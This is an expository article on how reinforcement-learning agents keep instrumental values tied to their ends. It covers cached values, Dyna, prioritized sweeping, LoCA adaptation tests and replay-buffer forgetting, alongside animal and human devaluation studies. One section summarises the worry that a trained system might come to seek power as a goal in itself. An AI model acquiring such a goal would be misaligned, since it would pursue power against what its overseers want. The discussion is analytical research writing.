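# Revaluation and replanning as ways to keep instrumental values tied to their ends

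## Means, ends and stored values

Revaluation and replanning are two ways to keep an artificial agent's means in line with the ends they serve. An end, or terminal goal, is something the agent wants for its own sake. A means, or instrumental goal, is something it wants only for what follows, as a traveller wants a train ticket. Trained agents usually act on a stored estimate of a means' usefulness, based on past experience, rather than working it out each time. They can therefore keep pursuing a means after it has stopped serving its end. Revaluation updates stored estimates until they match present conditions. Replanning sets a stored plan aside and derives the actions or subgoals from the end again.

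Most of the theory comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error from a numerical score. *Reinforcement Learning*, a 1996 survey by Kaelbling, Littman and Moore, describes the basic loop. On each step the agent receives some indication of the state of its environment and chooses an action. The environment then moves to a new state, and the agent receives a score. The agent's policy is the rule that maps states to actions, and learning should produce a policy that earns high scores over the long run. Nobody tells the agent which action is best. It sees only the immediate score and the next state, so it has to discover that an action with a low score now can lead to high scores later.

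### Reward and value

Reward is the number an agent receives after each action. It scores an outcome directly and represents the end. Value is the sum of the rewards the agent can expect from a state or an action onward, with each reward multiplied by a factor gamma, usually a little below 1, for every step of delay. At a gamma of 0.9, a reward of 10 counts for 9 if it is one step away and 8.1 if it is two steps away. Kaelbling and colleagues say gamma can be read as an interest rate, the probability of living another step, or a mathematical device that keeps an endless sum finite. In these terms, a means is anything that has value without any reward of its own. A state can bring no reward and still have a high value because of the rewards it leads to.

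The values of neighbouring states constrain one another. If the agent acts as well as it can from the next state onward, they satisfy the Bellman equation, which bears the name of the mathematician Richard Bellman:

$$Q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') \,\right]$$

Here Q(s,a) is the value of taking action a in state s, r is the reward that follows, and s′ is the next state. The "max" selects the best action a′ available in s′, and E averages over chance outcomes. An action's value is therefore its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best next action. A backup applies this equation once to update a single stored value from the reward and the values that follow it.

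How an agent makes its backups depends on whether it has a model, meaning a prediction of the state and reward that will follow each action. With a model, it can back up every state without moving, and repeat until the values stop changing. This procedure is called value iteration. The survey *Predictive representations* (Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues, 2024) explains that it is certain to reach the correct values if the model is accurate. But it takes a lot of computation, because the number of steps in each sweep is proportional to the number of actions times the square of the number of states. An agent can instead search forward from its current state alone, but the number of possible futures grows exponentially with their length.

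An agent without a model has to learn from experience. In temporal-difference learning, it takes an action, observes one reward and one next state, and moves the stored value a fraction of the way (the step size) towards the reward plus the discounted stored value of what comes next. Q-learning is the standard algorithm of this kind. "Bootstrapping" means using one stored estimate as part of the target for another. It speeds up learning because the agent can update values before it reaches the final outcome, but it also lets an error in one stored value spread to the values updated from it.

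Carvalho and colleagues describe storing values as giving up flexibility for speed. Looking up a cached value (one stored from past learning) takes almost no computation, but the value applies only to the query it was made for. When the environment changes, for example because a route closes or a reward shrinks, a model of the environment needs a correction in only one place. Many cached values need correcting, because each of them sums up a long run of consequences.

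### The corridor example

An agent stands at the entrance of a corridor. It can leave at once, which gives a reward of 2 and ends the episode. Or it can fetch a key from a side room, go to a locked door and open it, which gives a reward of 10 for the treasure inside and also ends the episode. The steps before opening the door give no reward. With a discount factor (gamma) of 0.9, opening the door is worth 10, going to the door from the key room is worth 9, and fetching the key is worth 8.1. The agent compares 8.1 with 2 and fetches the key. The three values all come from the same treasure, discounted over different numbers of steps, so adding them together would count it more than once.

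In change A, the treasure falls from 10 to 1. Fetching the key is now worth 0.81, so the agent should leave for a reward of 2 instead. Suppose it learns by one-step Q-learning, updating an action's value once each time it takes that action. The step size is 1, so each new target completely replaces the old value. The stored values then change as follows.

| | Opening the door | Going to the door | Fetching the key |
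|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 10 | 9 | 8.1 |
| After trip 1 | 1 | 9 | 8.1 |
| After trip 2 | 1 | 0.9 | 8.1 |
| After trip 3 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 |

On the first trip the agent fetches the key and updates the value of that action from the key room's stored 9, then walks to the door and updates that step from the door's stored 10. Both stored values are out of date. It corrects the last value in the chain only when it opens the door and receives 1. The correction moves back one step per trip, so the agent needs three trips, including this one, to correct the value of its first choice. On its fourth visit it compares 0.81 with 2 and leaves, having collected 1 three times when it could have had 2.

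A step size of 1 gives the shortest delay, but practical systems use smaller steps so that noise averages out. By the same arithmetic, the delay is eight trips at a step size of 0.5 and forty-five at 0.1, if the agent always takes the action with the higher stored value. A longer chain of means would add more trips.

Change B leaves the treasure at 10 but alters the way to it. Someone leaves the door open, and the agent can now reach it from the entrance in one step. Walking straight there is worth 9, and the key is no longer needed. The stored 8.1 for fetching the key is still accurate, because the detour still ends in a treasure of 10. But the agent has no accurate value for the direct walk, since any value it has stored dates from when the door was locked. If it always picks the highest stored value, it can keep fetching the key indefinitely, because every trip yields exactly what it expected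 and so produces no error to correct. A single try at the direct walk would be enough, since the backup would take the door's stored 10 and yield 9, but the agent's stored values give it no reason to make that try.

Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005) discuss the same two kinds of change in *Actions, Policies, Values, and the Basal Ganglia*, which concerns how brains control action. The worth of an outcome can change, as when a hungry rat eats its fill, or the routes to it can change, as when an experimenter blocks a passage in a maze. In both cases, they point out, the cached values do not change until the animal relearns each one, typically by going through the whole sequence from decision to outcome several times. A planner that searches a model needs only local experience of what changed to adjust.

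### Outcome devaluation in animals

Psychologists had a test for this sort of staleness before Q-learning existed. Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for one type of food and gave them a second type regardless of what they did. They then conditioned an aversion to the earned food in one group and to the free food in a control group. When the rats got the lever back, now without any food, those that disliked the earned food pressed less than the control group. The result held in two experiments, one with the two foods on separate days and one that alternated them within each session. Later tests confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong.

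Experimenters withhold the food during the test because otherwise the rats could learn from new experience that pressing now brings something unpleasant, and a drop in pressing would show only ordinary relearning. Without the food, any difference between the groups has to come from the rats' existing knowledge that pressing brings this food and that this food is now bad. The missing food also discourages pressing by itself, so, as Daw and colleagues note, the comparison has to be with control animals that are also tested without food.

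The same test can be run in the corridor. Suppose the agent starts at the door, opens it once for a reward of 1, and is then returned to the entrance. A Q-learning agent will fetch the key, because its stored value for doing so is still 8.1. An agent that plans with an updated model will compute a value of 0.81 for fetching the key and will leave instead.

Psychologists treat continued pressing after devaluation as a sign of habit because they suppose that habits and goal-directed actions depend on different associations. A goal-directed action depends on an association between the response and its outcome, so the animal responds less when the outcome loses value. A habit depends on an association between a stimulus and the response. The outcome helped to form that association during training but is not part of it, so a later change in the outcome's value does not affect the response. Behaviour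 tends to become more habitual with long training. When Adams compared amounts of training in 1982, rats that had made 100 rewarded presses cut back sharply after devaluation, while rats that had made 500 barely changed.

Distance from the reward also matters. Daw and colleagues review experiments in which pressing the lever had become habitual, while pushing the flap of the food tray, one step from the food, still depended on the food's current value. Some animals even performed the first action of a chain and then omitted the second, working for a reward they did not want. The corridor agent is similar after its first trip under change A, when the door's stored value has been corrected to 1 but the key's is still 8.1. Daw and colleagues explain the animals' behaviour differently, however. They propose that a caching system and a searching system run side by side, that the more reliable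 one controls the action, and that closeness to the reward favours search.

The inference from persistence to habit is weak in that it relies on finding no difference between groups. Turner and Balleine (2023), in *Stimulus control of habits*, object that animals that are confused or have impaired planning would also show no difference. To look for positive evidence, they trained 20 rats with two signals, each indicating which of two levers would earn the same sucrose pellets. Half the rats then acquired an aversion to the pellets. In a test without food, these rats pressed about as much as the others, and both groups still chose the lever that matched the signal, which is hard to explain by confusion. When pellets were available again, the averse rats pressed less. In a second experiment, pressing earned pellets on only half of one signal's presentations, and pressing during that signal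 remained sensitive to devaluation.

Researchers can also make the opposite mistake of seeing a habit when the outcome never really lost its value. In earlier studies of people, researchers used snacks as rewards, let participants eat one snack until they were full, and classed those who kept working for it as acting from habit. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, suspected that many of these people still wanted the snack. They replaced food with money and turned the devalued outcome into a financial loss. Most of their 107 participants then behaved in a goal-directed way, and three days of training produced no more habit than one. Persistence was more common among people for whom the devaluation had worked poorly, and a reanalysis of two earlier data sets found the same pattern. The evidence that repetition alone creates habits is thus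 much weaker for humans than for rats. The same ambiguity arises in tests on machines, where an agent that keeps fetching the key may hold a stale value, or the treasure may still be worth the trip under the agent's actual reward.

### From stale value to lasting goal

A stale value fades with enough experience. The larger worry is that a means might turn into a goal in its own right, which Hendrycks and colleagues (2023) call intrinsification in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*. Their main example is money. People first want it for what it buys, and many go on to pursue more of it with nothing particular to spend it on. They propose that this happens through association. Getting something one wants produces a reward signal in the brain, and because money regularly accompanies that experience, money alone eventually triggers the signal. Similarly, a system trained by reinforcement learning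 might come to seek conditions that often coincided with success during training. Power is a worrying candidate because it helps with so many tasks.

Hendrycks and colleagues label this part of their survey speculative, and the analogy with humans is incomplete. In the human case, the reward signal itself attaches to the money. In a Q-learning agent, the reward function doesn't change, and the key's value of 8.1 remains a forecast that further trips can correct. Caching alone therefore makes the agent behave for a while as if it had intrinsified the key, but the pursuit lasts only if something blocks the correction. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that agents that keep adapting after training are the ones exposed to goal drift. That seems right but incomplete, because adaptation also corrects stale values. If the corridor agent stops learning at the end of its training, then under change A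 it will fetch the key for a reward of 1 on every visit.

One analogy for subgoals is the staff of a growing company. The founders hire people to help, and those people hire others. Staff whose work no longer helps normally have to go, but a few are hard to dismiss, and the interests of the staff begin to shape what the company does. On this view, subgoals normally lapse when they stop serving the goal above them, and those that persist are exceptions that need explaining.

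In principle, changing the belief that supports a subgoal can show whether the subgoal is still only a means. A person who takes a vitamin purely for health will stop on learning that it does nothing. If the person has really taken in the news and keeps taking the vitamin, it has become more than a means. Outcome devaluation is a similar test that changes the value of the outcome instead of the belief about what leads to it.

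### Where a means can lodge

In an artificial agent, a means that no longer serves its end can persist in the value estimate, the policy, or the reward or stated goal.

Under change A, the Q-learning agent goes wrong because one of its value estimates is out of date. Its reward is correct, and it chooses sensibly given its estimates.

Many systems store the policy separately from the values. In an actor-critic system, the actor is the policy and chooses the actions, while the critic estimates their value, and those estimates are used to train the actor. Daw and colleagues distinguish cached values from the cached policy and note that only the policy ultimately determines what the agent does. If someone corrects the critic's estimate for fetching the key to 0.81, the actor may still fetch the key on nearly every visit until enough further training has weakened that tendency.

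The reward itself can contain a means if the people who specify it mix what they want with their beliefs about how to get it. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) analyse this problem in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*. If the corridor's designers gave a large enough reward for picking up the key, the agent would keep fetching it under change A, even after recalculating its values perfectly. For agents built on language models, the goal stated in their instructions or notes is a counterpart to the reward. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested whether such agents return to their original goal after completing a temporary one.

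A safeguard may repair one of these stores and leave another untouched, so each safeguard should be assessed on the same three questions. The first is whether new information reaches the stored value. With ordinary Q-learning, it does so after three trips under change A, and possibly never under change B. The second is whether the corrected value changes the action. It does so immediately when the agent chooses actions directly from its values, but may not when a separate policy chooses them. The third is how much computation and new experience the correction requires, and how much reward the agent loses while it is still wrong.

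## Background planning with a learned model (Dyna)

Under change A, a Q-learning agent needs three trips through the corridor to correct its first choice. Dyna lets the agent simulate most of those trips using a learned model of the environment. Sutton (1990), in *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming*, combined trial-and-error learning and planning in a single process that alternates between the real environment and the learned model.

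In Dyna-Q, the version based on Q-learning, every real step starts the same short cycle:

1. The agent acts in the real environment and observes the reward and the next state.
2. It updates the stored value of that action from the real transition, exactly as in Q-learning.
3. It updates its model, so that the model predicts this reward and this next state for the action.
4. It picks a state it has seen before and an action it has tried there, takes the model's prediction of what would follow, and updates the stored value as if this had really happened. It does this k times and then acts again.

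The update from an imagined transition is

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[\hat r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(\hat s',a') - Q(s,a)\right]$$

where α is the step size and the hats mark the model's predictions. Ordinary Q-learning uses the same formula with a real reward and a real next state. This is background planning, in the sense that the agent revises its stored values ahead of need instead of searching through possible futures at the moment of choice. Sutton, Szepesvári and colleagues (2012), in *Dyna-Style Planning with Linear Function Approximation and Prioritized Sweeping*, point out that acting, learning and planning can share the available time in any proportion, so the agent never has to finish planning before it acts. When it does act, it only looks up a value. The price is that the value may be wrong if too few background updates have run since the last change.

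### Change A in imagination

Suppose the model already has the new reward of 1 for opening the door, but the stored values are still 10, 9 and 8.1. The corridor has four state-action pairs: leaving, fetching the key, going to the door and opening it. Dyna picks one of them at random for each imagined update, and the step size is 1. To correct the values, it has to pick opening the door, whose value falls to 1, then going to the door, whose value falls to 0.9, and then fetching the key, whose value falls to 0.81. Any other pick leaves the values unchanged. Each of the three useful picks takes four tries on average, so the correction reaches the entrance after an average of 12 updates.

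The number of updates needed varies widely around that average. Twelve are enough about 61% of the time, and a 95% chance of success takes 23. An agent that has just opened the door itself needs only eight more on average, because its real update has already lowered the door's value. If it completes the updates it needs before it next stands at the entrance, it leaves at once, after one disappointing trip instead of three. *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms*, a paper on how the brain might plan, describes how Dyna can match a full planner with enough offline replay but degrades to plain Q-learning when it has too little time for replay.

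In a simple chain like this one, the average number of random updates needed is the number of steps in the chain times the number of state-action pairs. A ten-step chain in an environment with 1,000 pairs would take 10,000 updates on average. Almost all of them would change nothing, so ordering the updates well can save a lot of computation (the corridor would need only three).

Imagined trips carry a correction back along the chain, but the model still has to learn the new reward from real experience. If the model's reward estimate moves only a tenth of the way towards each new observation, to average out noise, the agent has to open the door 18 times before leaving looks better, even if it plans perfectly after every trip. Q-learning with the same step size takes 45 trips.

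Change B is harder for Dyna because the model still predicts a locked door. Every simulated walk straight to the door therefore fails, and more planning only repeats the error. One way to make the agent try the door would be to add a bonus for actions it has not tried for a long time.

A similar asymmetry appeared in DreamerV2, a modern descendant of Dyna that learns a neural-network model of its environment (a world model) and trains its policy on imagined sequences. In *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change*, Balloch (2024) changed the rules of small grid worlds after training and let the agents go on learning. DreamerV2 adapted when a different key began to open the door and when harmless lava became harmful. It never found the shortcut that opened when deadly lava became safe to cross. The averages cover only three runs, but one would expect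 this pattern. In the first two cases the old behaviour stopped working, which forced new experience on the agent. In the last case the old route still worked, so nothing forced the agent to try a new one.

### The Local Change Adaptation test

An agent with a model may still fail to use it for revaluation. *The LoCA Regret* (van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues, 2020) introduces a test for this, called Local Change Adaptation (LoCA). The test draws on experiments neuroscientists use to tell planning from habit in humans and animals.

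An episode can end in two places, T1 and T2, on opposite sides of the environment. In task A, the reward is 4 for reaching T1 and 2 for reaching T2. In task B, the reward for T1 drops to 1 and the reward for T2 stays at 2. All other rewards are zero. With a discount factor close to 1, the best policy is to head for T1 from almost everywhere in task A and for T2 from almost everywhere in task B. Once the agent enters a zone around T1, it can leave only by ending the episode.

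In phase 1 the agent trains on task A, and its episodes start all over the environment. In phase 2, which begins without any signal, the rewards switch to those of task B and every training episode starts inside the zone around T1. The agent can discover that T1 gives a reward of 1, but it gets no new experience outside the zone. From time to time the researchers freeze its learning and evaluate it from starting points across the whole environment. To do well, it has to head for T2 from places it has not seen since the change, without having collected T2's reward since then. The corridor version of outcome devaluation, in which the agent opens the door once and then returns to the entrance, is a small case of the same test.

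The 2020 version of the test had a third phase, in which the agent trained on task B everywhere. The score, called LoCA regret, was the number of training steps in that phase, weighted by how often the agent still failed to reach T2 in time during evaluations. An ideal planner scores 0, because it already heads for T2 when the phase begins. On a small grid, Q-learning scored about 39,500, while a planner that learned a table of transitions and ran value iteration scored 0, even when the researchers slowed its model learning tenfold or added irrelevant information to its observations.

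van Seijen and colleagues then tested MuZero, a system that searches ahead in a learned neural model and had set records on Atari games. The task was Mountain Car, a standard exercise in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill, with a second goal added at the bottom. MuZero's best regret was 2,240. Sarsa(λ), a learning method with no model that spreads each correction over several recent steps, scored 7,300. MuZero had clearly gained something from its model, but it was still well short of the ideal on a very simple task. They also tried PlaNet, another system with a learned neural model, but it could not solve the task in the first place, so they gave it no score.

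Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues (2022) simplified the test in *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*. They objected that in phase 3 the agent sees the whole environment again, so its speed there depends on many things besides planning, such as how well it explores. Their version compares the agent's average return with that of the best policy during phases 1 and 2. An agent that gets close to the best return in both phases counts as adaptive, and one that does so only in phase 1 counts as non-adaptive. If the agent fails phase 1, the test is inconclusive. This version gives less information about how adaptive an agent is, but it isolates what matters for revaluation, which is whether information from one place changes decisions elsewhere.

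### Planners that differ in one detail

Having a learned model did not ensure that a planner switched to T2. Wan and colleagues compared three planners on a grid where a quarter of all moves went in a random direction. All three learned a table of transitions and rewards, made one value update per time step and chose actions by looking ahead in the model. The first had a one-step model and updated a randomly chosen state. The second had the same model but updated only the agent's current state. The third updated random states but had a model that predicted two steps ahead. All three performed about equally well in phase 1, but only the first switched to T2 in phase 2.

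The planner that updated only the value of its current state failed because the agent is always inside the zone in phase 2, so values outside it never change, however accurate the model is. In the corridor, such an agent would stand at the door and keep revising the value of opening it, without ever working back to the key. Wan and colleagues suspect that the same fault partly explains MuZero's result, since MuZero computes value targets only for states it has visited.

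The two-step model failed because its predictions still reflected the old policy. It takes the current state and action and predicts where the agent will be two steps later, which depends on what the agent does at the second step. The agent learned to head for T1 during phase 1, so the model predicts that after a step towards T2 the agent will turn back. The model gets no new data outside the zone to correct this, so planning with it cannot find a route to T2.

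van Seijen and colleagues had already seen how costly this can be. When they lengthened the model's prediction from one step to five, regret without any earlier training on task A fell from about 43,000 to 34,500, so the longer model helped with learning a single task. LoCA regret rose from about 1,700 to 34,800. They offered this dependence on the old policy as a possible explanation for MuZero's shortfall. The two explanations are compatible, and neither group ran an experiment on MuZero that would separate them.

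An agent that partly revalues its options can do worse than one that doesn't revalue them at all. In phase 2 of the 2022 experiment, Sarsa(λ) scored higher than the two failed planners because it kept heading for T1 and collected a reward of 1 each time. The planners had learned enough to stop heading for T1 but could not plan a way to T2, so they mostly wandered back and forth and earned nothing.

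### When the model goes stale

The grid planners kept a separate entry for each state and action, so a new reward at T1 could not alter their entries for T2. Neural networks have trouble when the environment changes, both because they share parameters across all states and because they usually learn from a replay buffer, a large store of past transitions sampled at random during training.

Wan and colleagues tested PlaNet and DreamerV2 on a simulated two-joint arm, which the agents controlled from small colour images. The arm had to reach one of two targets in opposite corners, with a one-way boundary around one of them. One version of each agent kept its whole replay buffer when the rewards changed. For the other version, the researchers emptied the buffer at the change and refilled it with 50 episodes of random behaviour, which gave the agent a hint it would not normally have. Neither version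 of either agent adapted to the new rewards.

PlaNet's failure is more informative because PlaNet plans at the moment of choice and does not bootstrap from a value function, so it has no cached values that could go stale. The fault had to lie in its model, and the researchers' maps of predicted reward for the two agents support this. When DreamerV2 kept its buffer, the model overestimated the reward at T1 throughout phase 2 and even in phase 3, because old transitions with a reward of 4 were still in the training data. When the buffer was cleared, the model predicted the reward at T1 correctly but was badly wrong everywhere else, because the network had overwritten its earlier predictions, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting.

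The corridor shows the scale of this dilemma. Suppose the buffer holds 1,000 records of the door giving a reward of 10, and the model predicts the average of the rewards in the buffer. After one opening under change A, the prediction is 9.99. The agent would have to open the door more than 5,100 times before leaving looked better. A buffer that holds only the latest 1,000 transitions discards the old records much sooner. But if the agent spends those 1,000 transitions at the door, the buffer no longer holds any record of the reward of 2 for leaving, and the network's prediction of that reward can drift.

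Learned models can therefore become outdated, just as cached values can. The agent learns its reward model from past experience, and planning with an outdated model produces outdated values.

### Why a linear planner succeeded

Wan and colleagues got one agent with approximate values and an approximate model to pass the test on Mountain Car. They started from Sutton and colleagues' linear Dyna, which describes each state by a long list of features and predicts rewards, next features and values as weighted sums of them. Only a few features are active in each state, so learning about one region barely changes the predictions for another. The model learns from each transition as it arrives and keeps no replay buffer, so old data can't interfere. It also predicts one step ahead for a given action, so its predictions don't depend on the old policy.

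Even so, the original algorithm failed in phase 2. It planned from artificial states with a single feature switched on, whereas real states in Mountain Car have several. Wan and colleagues changed only the starting points for planning, which they drew from a buffer of feature lists from states the agent had visited. The modified version, adaptive linear Dyna, came close to the best possible return in phase 2 at every level of randomness they tried.

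At first sight this clashes with a theorem. Sutton and colleagues proved that, under suitable conditions on the model, linear Dyna converges to the same values wherever the imagined transitions start, provided the starting points cover all directions of the feature space. With the next features given by a matrix F and the rewards by a vector b, the weights θ of the value function settle at

$$\theta = (I - \gamma F^{\top})^{-1} b$$

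and the distribution of starting points does not appear in the formula. But the proof concerns the value of a fixed policy. Revaluation requires the agent to change its policy, and Sutton and colleagues say that the theory for that case is less clear. Wan and colleagues suggest that in phase 1 linear Dyna's ordinary learning from real transitions had covered for its poor planning. In phase 2 that learning reached only the zone around T1.

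They then built the same design with neural networks for the value function and the model, adding a replay buffer to train the model. They varied the size of the buffer and tried drawing half of each training sample from transitions that had led to a reward. A large buffer combined with this sampling worked best, but still produced an inferior policy in phase 2. When they trained the model for longer, it eventually lost the reward at T2 altogether. The planning method was much the same as in the linear version, so the difference seems to come from how the two kinds of model store what they learn.

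### Forgetting only what is nearby

A replay buffer normally discards its oldest records first, wherever they come from. *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* (Rahimi-Kalahroudi, Rajendran and colleagues, 2023) describes a buffer that instead discards the oldest record near the new one, so fresh experience at T1 replaces stale experience at T1 and leaves the records of T2 in place.

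To do this, the agent needs to measure which states are near each other. At the start of training, it moves at random and trains a network to map each state to a point, so that states one action apart land close together and other states land further apart. It then freezes this network. For every new transition, it computes the distance to all the records in the buffer and counts those within a set radius. If the count has reached a fixed limit, it deletes the oldest record within the radius. It then stores the new transition. A higher limit delays the removal of stale records, because a neighbourhood that holds 100 records needs 100 new ones before the last stale record is gone.

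PlaNet and DreamerV2 train on sequences instead of single transitions, and removing records from a sequence would break it. For these agents, the researchers kept the sequences and erased only the outdated rewards, so the model could still learn from the transitions but not from those rewards.

With the new buffer, all three deep agents tested (a neural version of Dyna-Q, PlaNet and DreamerV2) came close to the best return in phase 2, which each had failed with an ordinary buffer. On the arm task, DreamerV2 with a large ordinary buffer predicted a reward of about 2.5 at T1, where the true reward was 1. With a small ordinary buffer, it predicted the reward at T1 correctly but forgot T2. With local forgetting, it predicted the reward at T1 correctly and kept a sufficiently accurate model elsewhere. The new buffer was also far smaller. On Mountain Car, it held about 30,000 transitions at the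 end, compared with 4.5 million in the best ordinary buffer.

In these experiments, neural Dyna-Q with the largest ordinary buffers reached nearly the best return early in phase 2 on a simple grid with 256 states. At that point, the buffers held enough new records to correct T1 and enough old ones to preserve T2. Performance then declined as the buffers lost old data or the mixture shifted. A short test that ended before this decline would have missed the failure.

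Local forgetting has its own drawbacks. The agent must compare each new transition with every record in the buffer. It also relies on random movement at the start to cover the relevant states, which would fail in an environment that is hard to explore. The experiments changed only rewards. If the routes changed too, as under change B, the frozen distance measure could become wrong. The arm needed only about 25 actions to reach a target, so the results provide little evidence about long chains of means.

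*Partial Models for Building Adaptive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Alver, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and Precup, 2024) divides the model instead of the buffer. Its agent groups states by the rewards they bring and gives each group its own reward predictor. When a classifier detects a reward that does not fit, the agent clears the old records for that group and retrains that group's predictor with the rest of the model frozen. The agent also draws equal numbers of records from each group, because random samples in phase 2 consist mostly of transitions with a reward of 1, which pull all predictions toward 1.

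Agents with partial models adapted much faster than agents with local forgetting, including when the rewards were noisy and when the zone around T1 became slippery. Complete separate models tripled memory use and running time, while separate reward predictors on a shared network used about as much of both as an ordinary agent. However, the method fits the test rather closely. In every run, the agent found three groups of states, which correspond exactly to T1, T2 and everything else. A world where rewards shift gradually, or where many places give similar rewards for different reasons, would be harder to divide into groups.

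The agents that failed these tests date from 2018 to 2020, and later world models may behave differently. But the choice between keeping stale data and forgetting can arise whenever a network learns its model from stored experience, and good results on an unchanging task would not reveal it.

### Rest and replay in people

Dyna predicts that idle time should improve later decisions, even if nothing new happens during it. Gershman, Markman and Otto (2014), in *Retrospective Revaluation in Sequential Decision Making*, tested this with students playing for small sums. Participants first chose between A, which paid 2 cents, and B, which paid 1 cent, and each choice led to a different second screen. They learned where each choice led, and then learned the payments for the first choice alone. They came to choose B only about 12% of the time. Next they practised on the two later screens alone and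 found that the one behind B paid 10 or 25 cents, while the other paid 1 or 2 cents. Finally, they made the first choice ten more times without seeing any payments.

A Q-learner would still prefer A, because it never passed through B and reached the large reward in the same run. A Dyna agent would have raised B's value in the background. Some groups had to count tones while they practised on the later screens, to interfere with this background updating. The table gives the share of final choices that went to B.

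| Manipulation | Participants | With it | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting tones during later-screen practice | 119 | 0.41 | 0.56 |
| The same, with 30 practice trials | 172 in both rows | 0.33 | 0.53 |
| The same, with 50 practice trials | | 0.54 | 0.45 |
| Three minutes' rest after practice with tones | 106 | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Counting tones during the final choices | 40 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| The same, with clearer instructions | 92 | 0.48 | 0.46 |

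Counting tones during practice reduced the switch to B, and extra practice or a short rest with piano music offset this. The rest result is the most relevant to Dyna, because people learned nothing new during the three-minute rest. Gershman and colleagues report 117 degrees of freedom for the rest test, but 106 participants would give 104. This looks like a slip, and the same statistic would still be significant at the 5% level with 104. Counting tones during the final choices made no significant difference, which suggests that people had planned beforehand rather than while choosing.

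Rewards on the later screens no longer counted in the final choices, so A was again the better option, and a careful planner would have chosen it. Even in the last experiment, where the instructions stated this explicitly, participants chose B almost half the time. On the Dyna account, background planning had raised a stored value that the final task then made irrelevant. Some participants may instead have misunderstood the task and planned two steps ahead, and Gershman and colleagues accept that other models could explain part of their data. If the Dyna account is right, the result shows a limit of any cached value, even a freshly revised one, because the value was computed for a task that may differ from the one the agent now faces.

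These experiments varied rest but did not measure what happened during it. In *Offline replay supports planning in human reinforcement learning*, Momennejad, Otto and colleagues (2018) scanned the brains of 24 people while they played a thief searching buildings for money. In two of each player's four rounds, the payments at the second stage changed halfway through, which reversed the best first move. Players learned the new payments by visiting only the second stage, with three 30-second rests in between, and then chose their first move four times without feedback. They switched their first move reliably in the rounds with a change and not in the others.

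The first stage showed a face and the second stage scenes, or the other way round, so the researchers could look for brain activity typical of the first-stage category during the rests, when no such picture had appeared for some time. They ignored the first ten seconds of each rest to avoid traces of what the players had just seen. In rounds with a change, players with more of this activity switched more (a rank correlation of 0.54). There was no such relation in rounds without a change (−0.13), and activity typical of the second stage did not predict switching either. One would expect this pattern from Dyna, which has to bring back the earlier state to update its value from the later one. Replay also declined from the first rest to the third, as the new payments became less surprising.

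With 24 people, a correlation of this kind is fragile, and it cannot show that replay caused the switching. More engaged people might both replay and switch more, although the rounds without a change are evidence against the simplest version of that explanation. The scanner also detected only a category of picture, not a particular memory. Momennejad and colleagues measured this sign of replay without controlling it, and Gershman and colleagues, who assigned rest at random, could not observe replay. Together, the two studies support the narrower claim that, between tasks, people can revise the value of an earlier choice without making it again.

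## Choosing which values to update first

Dyna picks its imagined updates at random, and most of them change nothing. In the corridor, it needs 12 updates on average when three would be enough. Prioritized sweeping avoids most of this waste by working backwards from the place where something changed. *Prioritized Sweeping* (Moore and Atkeson, 1993) and *Efficient Learning and Planning Within the Dyna Framework* (Peng and Williams, 1993) proposed closely related versions of this method.

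### Working backwards from a surprise

The method adds two things to Dyna's model. For every state, the agent keeps a list of predecessors, meaning the earlier states and actions that it has seen lead there. It also keeps a queue of states that need an update, with the most urgent at the front. After each real step, it proceeds as follows:

1. It corrects its model and puts the state it has just left at the front of the queue.
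2. It takes the front state off the queue, recomputes that state's value from the model and notes the size of the change.
3. For each predecessor, it multiplies this change by the probability that the predecessor's action leads to the changed state. The result is the predecessor's priority.
4. If the priority is above a small threshold, it adds the predecessor to the queue, or moves it forward if it is already there with a lower priority.
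5. It returns to step 2, until the queue is empty or it has used up its allowance of updates.

The priority of a predecessor s̄, whose action ā can lead to the changed state s, is therefore

$$p(\bar s) = P(s \mid \bar s, \bar a)\,\lvert \Delta V(s) \rvert$$

where ΔV(s) is the change in the value of s. A predecessor that leads to s only one time in ten gets a tenth of the priority, because only about a tenth of the change will reach it.

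Suppose that, under change A, the agent has just opened the door and its model now predicts a reward of 1. The sweep then takes three updates to work back to the entrance.

| State updated | Old value | New value | Change | Added to the queue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Door | 10 | 1 | 9 | Key room, priority 9 |
| Key room | 9 | 0.9 | 8.1 | Entrance, priority 8.1 |
| Entrance | 8.1 | 2 | 6.1 | Nothing |

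The entrance's value ends at 2 because fetching the key is worth only 0.81 and leaving is now the better action. That last update recomputes the values of two actions, so counting each action separately gives four computations, still far fewer than 12.

The gap widens as the environment grows, because a sweep along a simple chain takes only as many updates as the chain has steps. The ten-step chain among 1,000 pairs needs 10 updates instead of 10,000. This is the best case, since each state in the chain has a single predecessor. In an open space, the agent can enter each square from several neighbours, so the sweep spreads to more pairs. Checking predecessors and ordering the queue also take time.

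In *Memory-based Reinforcement Learning*, Moore and Atkeson compared the method with optimistic Dyna, which treats rarely tried actions as promising. Both could update ten states per real step. The table shows how many real steps each needed in mazes of four sizes before 98% of its later decisions were optimal.

| States in the maze | Optimistic Dyna | Prioritized sweeping |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 300 | 150 |
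| 117 | 900 | 1,200 |
| 605 | 21,000 | 6,000 |
| 4,528 | 245,000 | 59,000 |

Prioritized sweeping's advantage over Dyna grew with maze size, except in the 117-state maze, where Dyna did better. The advantage shrank when half of all moves went astray at random. In the largest maze, Dyna then needed 310,000 steps and prioritized sweeping needed 200,000. The mazes never changed, so these results are about initial learning and give only indirect evidence about revaluation.

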